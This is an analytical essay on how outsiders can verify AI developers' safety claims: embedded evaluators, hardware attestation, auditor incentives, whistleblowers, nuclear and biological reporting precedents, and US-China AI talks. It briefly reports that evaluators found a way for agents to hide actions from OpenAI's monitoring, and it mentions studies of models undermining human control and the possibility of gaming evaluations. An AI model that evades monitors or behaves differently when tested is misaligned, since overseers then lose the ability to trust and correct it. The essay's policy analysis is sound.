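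METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

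The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much capacity such work needs. The evaluators had six days on site to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the evaluators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A misuse evaluator who had to search millions of customer conversations would face the same difficulty and would also have to protect the customers' privacy.

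### The pledges of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also mentioned editorial freedom for evaluators.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports but does remove confidential information. Anthropic had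 named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models undermine human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

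The new work had barely begun, if at all, by the end of November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December as its start, while Apollo gave no date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI says these first assessments concern models during training and internal use. None of the four is due to check how well OpenAI's filters and account bans stop terrorists. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

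The terms also fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has somewhat better protection, since OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

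Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Caution in a first trial is understandable. Two of Transluce's terms are worth copying in any later agreement: Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

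### Matching the tested system to the public one

Even a thorough evaluation is of little use if the public gets a different system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. This was sensible for studying the models' own behaviour, and both companies disclosed it, but the results couldn't establish how well the complete products resisted misuse. OpenAI has written that the software around a model can change its performance, and that a good report states which claim a test is meant to address.

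A dishonest developer could also deliberately give evaluators a different system from the one the public uses. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI evaluator can similarly test the public product through accounts opened under other names. Suppose Northmere's official test system refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests and the public product refuses 170 of the same 200. If both systems had the same underlying refusal rate, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons, so Northmere would have to explain it.

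Protected hardware could provide more direct evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. The process, called attestation, would work roughly like this:

1. For the test, the chip loads the model and its filters into the sealed area and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
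2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in its hardware. The evaluator checks the signature and records which system she tested.
3. After release, the chips serving the public produce signed fingerprints in the same way. If these match the first one, the public is using the files she tested.

The developer wouldn't have to hand over its model, and the evaluator wouldn't have to reveal her questions. The questions should stay secret because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure part of the computation took just over a minute. It also describes a test by MLCommons, an industry group, in which Google could not see the prompts.

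Attesting to safeguards is harder than attesting to a model, because the fingerprint would have to include the filters' settings, the rules that send a question to one model or another, and the exceptions for trusted customers. Northmere's change of 12 August would produce a new fingerprint, so a regulator would know at once that something had changed, though not whether the filter had become weaker. Human reviewers cannot be fingerprinted, so the method largely does not cover account bans. Northmere could also run other servers without attestation. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult.

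Much of this technology was not ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. They expected minimal versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its signature. They also judged that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. A regulator checking a domestic company may not need chips that can withstand such an attack, because it can also send inspectors to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology.

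### Who checks the checkers

An evaluator who depends on a developer has reasons to be lenient with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for the evaluators' work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. Refusing fees removes only part of the problem, because access is also valuable to a research organisation and the developer can decline to renew it. Goodfire has a more obvious conflict of interest. thezvi notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down.

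Illinois lets the developer hire its own auditor but forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor may still want to please the developer in order to be hired again. It would be better for developers to pay a levy to a regulator, which would then choose the auditor.

Accreditation could exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, but they are voluntary. Transluce will use them to describe its work at OpenAI. American financial auditors, by contrast, face binding rules. An audit firm must disclose in writing any relationship that might affect its independence, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. Charnock and colleagues warn against excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company, since few other people have the expertise.

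A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 took a first step towards accrediting AI auditors. It provided for them to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report their misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to trace and discipline, but it alone wouldn't show that an auditor can recognise a weak red-team exercise.

Other industries rely more on officials. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal banking agency keeps a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues use these as models for embedded evaluators, but an AI company can currently refuse to admit an evaluator or end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings, and a bank can't do either to its examiner. The drawback of using officials is that the government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay far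 more.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and that each developer be free to choose whether to join one. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants private bodies to compete on their costs, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

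The legal protection would be very valuable to a developer that fears being sued after a terrorist attack. But it would limit victims' ability to sue, and competition among oversight bodies could favour the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but their success would depend largely on whether the government was willing to withdraw a popular body's authority. A developer that misled its overseer should also lose the protection, since otherwise it could gain immunity for the harm its false report concealed.

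A 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, followed a similar plan. The state's attorney general would designate private oversight organisations, and developers certified by those organisations would get some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. A certificate for misuse safeguards would be most credible if it expired whenever the developer loosened a major filter.

### Whistleblowers

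Employees can reveal what a developer has hidden from every official checker. If Northmere dropped 100 failed tests from its results, the person who ran them would know. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can verify a wide range of claims. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have grudges, and few employees see the whole system, so an investigator still has to check what they say. Their information is often most useful for helping an auditor decide where to look.

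California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The law does not cover a salesperson who discovers that customers are getting looser filters than the company admits, though the state's general whistleblower law may protect her. Embedded evaluators are not the developer's employees, so Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators' contracts to preserve any whistleblowing rights and protect them from retaliation.

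Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

The terms of the new evaluations could add to this fear. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with a complaint about management would still have to let management know that she was talking to the evaluators.

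### When a false report pays

Checking deters lies only if the penalty for a discovered lie is large enough. For a company that cares only about money, a false report loses money on average when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from lying. Suppose auditors examine half the figures in a filing and recognise four in five of the false ones they examine, and officials then punish half of those. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 percent.

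At that 20 percent chance, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion brings in that much in less than 11 minutes. For that company, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $300 million, with an expected cost of $60 million, or a little over two days' revenue.

How much a developer gains by lying depends on what the lie achieves. Suppose an honest report would delay a new model by 30 days, and the model would add 10 percent to revenue. Ignoring costs, the developer would gain about $82 million by lying. The EU's fine would deter the lie only if the chance of punishment exceeded 27 percent, and California's would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

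Better checking therefore deters lying more where fines are large. If a whistleblower gave the EU a second, independent 20 percent chance of catching the lie, the total chance of catching it would rise to 36 percent and the expected fine to $108 million, enough to make this lie unprofitable. In California, the same whistleblower would add only $160,000 to the expected fine.

The sum omits several consequences of being caught. Business customers may leave, and losing 1 percent of a year's revenue, or $100 million, would matter far more than California's fine. Several false statements could count as several violations, and New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. Lawsuits can expose internal records that contradict earlier statements. California sued OpenAI in November over what its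 attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Cases like this may raise both the chance of being caught and the losses that follow.

The calculation also assumes that someone has decided to lie. A larger fine would not prevent an honest mistake, such as one caused by a faulty automatic grader, but an auditor who regraded a sample of answers by hand might well find it.

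## Reports between states and the precedent of Resolution 1540

A government can do little about a foreign developer with no local assets, or about model weights that people have already downloaded, so it needs to know what other governments require of their own developers. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a useful precedent for reports between states on these requirements, because it also concerns non-state actors and makes each state responsible for controlling the companies and individuals in its territory.

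### What Resolution 1540 asks of states

The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the public learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a private network selling nuclear technology to several countries. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did. The resolution makes four demands:

1. States must not support non-state actors who try to make, obtain, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
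2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things or to help or finance them.
3. They must control the materials involved, by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports and the money behind them.
4. They should report within six months on what they have done or intend to do.

The first three provisions bind every UN member. In the fourth, the Security Council only "calls upon" states to report, and a state that doesn't report faces no penalty.

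A committee of the Council's fifteen members reviews the reports with a small group of experts. The experts enter each state's measures in a table with several hundred fields, such as whether the state has a law against private biological weapons and what the punishment is. The committee can ask questions, and it puts states that want help in touch with states that offer it. It has no inspectors and visits a country only by invitation. It says that its tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

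Most states missed the October 2004 deadline. By April 2006, 129 had reported, and about 185 of the UN's 193 members have now done so at least once. Participation is high for a system without penalties, but reaching that level took many years. The reports vary greatly in quality, from a page or two to detailed lists of laws. The committee's periodic reviews have found persistent gaps, especially in how states account for and secure biological materials. Later resolutions only encourage states to send updates, so the information on a country may be old.

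The reports also contain more about laws than about what the laws achieve. A government can truthfully report that it bans private biological weapons even if no official has ever visited a laboratory. A system card that lists a developer's filters but gives no test results has the same weakness.

### Biological returns and nuclear inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year and expanded the exchange in 1991. Each member is supposed to send a return by 15 April covering its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. For decades most members sent no return, and only a little over half send one now.

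The returns that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention can help other countries understand what an honest state's laboratories do, but nobody is responsible for checking them. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union filed returns while running a huge secret biological weapons programme. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, replying to Chan, cites the convention as an example of how hard verification can be to achieve.

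With nuclear safeguards, by contrast, inspectors check what states report. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A plant's operator keeps records and reports to a national authority, the authority reports to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors visit the plant to compare the records with the material there.

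For example, if a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should have 110. If inspectors measure 106, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is half the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The gap may be measurement error, but the operator has to explain it.

Such checks have exposed a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused the IAEA's request for further access, and the IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council. The discovery did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006, but it gave other governments more than a decade's warning.

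Inspectors can also miss what a state never declares. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material and found it in order, while Iraq secretly pursued a bomb, partly at undeclared sites. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. States choose whether to sign it.

| | Resolution 1540 | Biological returns | Nuclear safeguards |
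|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Laws and controls against non-state actors | Laboratories, defence programmes, outbreaks | Quantity and location of nuclear material |
| Frequency | Once, with voluntary updates | Yearly | Continuing |
| Participation | About 185 of 193 UN members, at least once | A little over half of members | Nearly all states without nuclear weapons |
| Who checks | Experts, on paper | Nobody | Inspectors, on site |
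| Main weakness | Laws may exist only on paper | False or missing returns | Undeclared sites |

The nuclear declarations are the most useful of the three, mainly because outsiders can compare the numbers in them with something physical. A specific questionnaire also helps, even without inspectors, because a blank field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in an essay. Resolution 1540 also gives poorer states a reason to admit gaps, since they may get money or training to fix them. States have much less to gain from being candid in their biological returns.

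### A reporting chain for AI

Zheng Lefeng, who also replied to Chan, argues that the nuclear system restrained non-state actors partly because governments had to regulate the institutions, companies and individuals under their jurisdiction. He wants the United States and China to use the UN to clarify states' responsibilities for preventing AI misuse. This resembles a version of Resolution 1540 for AI, though he doesn't mention the resolution or design a reporting system. The following chain is an illustration, not a published proposal, and uses Northmere, the invented developer whose filter became looser in August.

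1. Northmere sends its quarterly report and confidential supplement to a national authority.
2. The authority plants some attacks of its own on Northmere's service, compares the results with the report and orders repairs where necessary.
3. Each government tells the others every year which developers it covers, what it requires of them, how it checked their reports and what it found. It passes on urgent weaknesses immediately.
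4. A small international office compares the governments' reports with independent tests, asks about discrepancies and arranges help for countries that lack experts.

In the third step, governments would need to report the lowest result as well as the average, perhaps without naming the company. Suppose a country has four developers, three of which catch 90 percent of planted attacks while the fourth catches 40 percent. An attacker can use the fourth developer's model, so reporting only the average of 77.5 percent would make the country's safeguards look stronger than they are.

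Most countries have no frontier developer, but they would still have something to report. Many have cloud companies that could host an open-weight model after someone has removed its refusals, and current laws mostly do not cover such companies. A duty modelled on Resolution 1540 could require each state to regulate its cloud companies, wherever the model's original developer is based. States could also report whether their DNA suppliers screen orders, since screening would help even if every AI safeguard failed.

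Parts of the first step already exist. The EU's AI Office receives detailed reports on models, and Chinese regulators receive filings that are mostly about content. The United States is further behind at the federal level. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the companies in its voluntary accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The milestones include controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, but they do not include a report to the government on safeguards against terrorists.

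### Where the precedent fails

Resolution 1540 binds states, whereas companies control AI safeguards and can change them in an afternoon. A law against private nerve gas can remain useful for twenty years without changing, so an old report on it still has some value, but a report on a biology filter goes out of date quickly. If governments exchanged AI reports every 15 April, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange theirs, other countries would learn of Northmere's change of 12 August eight months later. Yearly reports could cover laws, budgets and inspection methods, but weaknesses in particular models would need a much faster channel.

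The nuclear precedent fails for a different reason. When plutonium leaves a plant, less remains, so inspectors can find a loss by weighing what is left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a jailbreak doesn't use anything up, so an inspector of AI developers has no quantity that must balance. She could compare a developer's list of planted attacks with its logs, but she would learn only about the tests, not about attackers the developer never noticed.

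The two leading AI powers also have not accepted for themselves what they ask of others. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China allow the IAEA to inspect only the civilian facilities they offer. Both can also veto a Security Council resolution. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). President Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A binding resolution on AI therefore seems very unlikely for now.

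### Sharing knowledge and proving it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. One of the main obstacles is that states can share what they know about a risk but struggle to prove, without exposing secrets, that they are dealing with it.

Suppose China reports that one of its developers catches 90 percent of planted test requests for help with biological attacks. To check this, American officials would want the test requests, the logs and access to the model. The requests would show which pathogens worry Chinese scientists, and the logs would contain customers' conversations. Access to the model could reveal how it works and how to attack it. The same officials would refuse to give China the equivalent material from American developers. Hardware attestation would solve only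 part of this problem.

Some knowledge doesn't need this kind of proof. If American officials send China a jailbreak, Chinese developers can test it on their own models without having to trust the sender. The recipient might also use it against American models, so the sender would normally wait until its own developers had fixed the weakness. Methods of testing safeguards are safer to share, and the recipient can judge these for itself too. It can't do the same with a claim such as "our companies monitor their users".

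The two countries also differ in how much outsiders can test their models without permission. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes China's models as almost all open source, so American testers can download them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The leading American models are closed, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have to rely more on what American companies and the US government tell them.

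### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the talks' failure partly on who attended. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Zheng also cites the political transition in the United States and the two sides' different perceptions of the threat. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

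After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That goal would be hard to reconcile with releasing open-weight models. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a much less specific commitment.

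In September the talks turned to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on the 20th and that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations. "First" evidently means the first in the new series, which does not include the Geneva talks.

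After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions non-state actors or defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. If the two governments adopted California's definition of an incident, they wouldn't have to tell each other about a foiled biological plot.

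Expectations for November were higher. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on the 10th that the countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Reuters' sources said other planned talks would concern potential misuse. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the alert channel was not yet working and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

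Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The main result Bessent announced afterwards was an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding applies to armies, so it would not stop a terrorist from misusing a chatbot.

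Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He did not publicly list what the rules would contain. The dialogue was due to meet again after the summit, on 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Whether that meeting took place is unconfirmed, so officials may have discussed misuse there or in private without announcing it. On the public record, the May protocol has become a general dialogue and an unfinished alert channel. The two presidents were expected to hold another summit in Miami in December.

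### How much to attempt

Chan's proposals would go well beyond this record. Besides common guidelines on what models may output, he wants the United States and China to share information about people who try to misuse models. They could exchange examples of prompts and answers, along with these users' patterns of behaviour, likely aims and possible identities. If a group such as Boko Haram used both American and Chinese chatbots, each country's developers might see only half of its plan, and that half might look harmless on its own. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

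Names are the most troublesome part of this. A Chinese list of suspicious users could include political dissidents, and an American list could help Chinese police find dissidents. The countries could avoid much of this problem by first sharing attackers' methods, such as a new way of splitting a request about a pathogen across several accounts, and sharing identities only case by case through existing police channels. Developers could use information about methods immediately, whereas a named attacker would often have already changed accounts.

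Chan also proposes a hotline between the two governments. If an attacker disguised an attack on one country so that it seemed to come from the other, for example, a quick call could prevent retaliation against the wrong target. A hotline doesn't require either side to reveal much about its safeguards, which may explain why the governments have made more progress on it than on any of his other proposals.

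O'Hanlon supports sharing information and basic safety standards but doubts that they will be enough. He argues that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make arms control easier. He sees some promise in screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis, and in "societal verification" of what leading scientists are doing. Even these measures will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, which he thinks would require China and Taiwan to settle their dispute. If he is right, effective controls are a long way off, though a developer can still fix a jailbreak that a rival country reports while the dispute continues.

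To deal with distrust, Qi Haotian proposes starting small. Countries would adopt basic limits on chemical and biological outputs in parallel, while their regulators and researchers held a few technical exchanges and worked through hypothetical crises together. Each step would test whether the next was worth taking. He also warns against restrictions that would keep AI from poorer countries, many of which are more exposed to cybercrime and less able to police it.

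MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest effort than Chan does. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly about a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. The two sides would not trade concessions. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-source models, though the experts could discuss how to make open models safer. Red lines and limits on releases might follow much later, once the two sides trust each other more.

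This modest plan suits knowledge that states can use without verifying it. It would avoid the problem that arose in Geneva if both governments sent qualified experts and officials senior enough to give them authority. The plan's weakness is that nothing would oblige either country to act on what it learned. American officials could explain how to make a safeguard hard to remove, and a Chinese developer could still keep releasing models without one. An American developer could likewise ignore a warning from China.

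In a slightly more ambitious exchange, each government would also report what it had done with the information it received. If the United States passed on a jailbreak in March, China could report in June how many of its developers' models had been vulnerable and how many had since been fixed. American testers could check the answer for any model they could download or use online. China could ask the United States for the same kind of report, although it would have more trouble checking it. The two governments would borrow the practice of follow-up questions from Resolution 1540's committee without needing a treaty or inspectors.

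Developers would still have to supply the facts. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China AI dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on even a few requirements, such as testing for universal jailbreaks and telling a national authority the result, they would have something specific to report to each other. A shared questionnaire for developers would demand far less of either government than an arms control treaty for AI, which Chan himself told AFP is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
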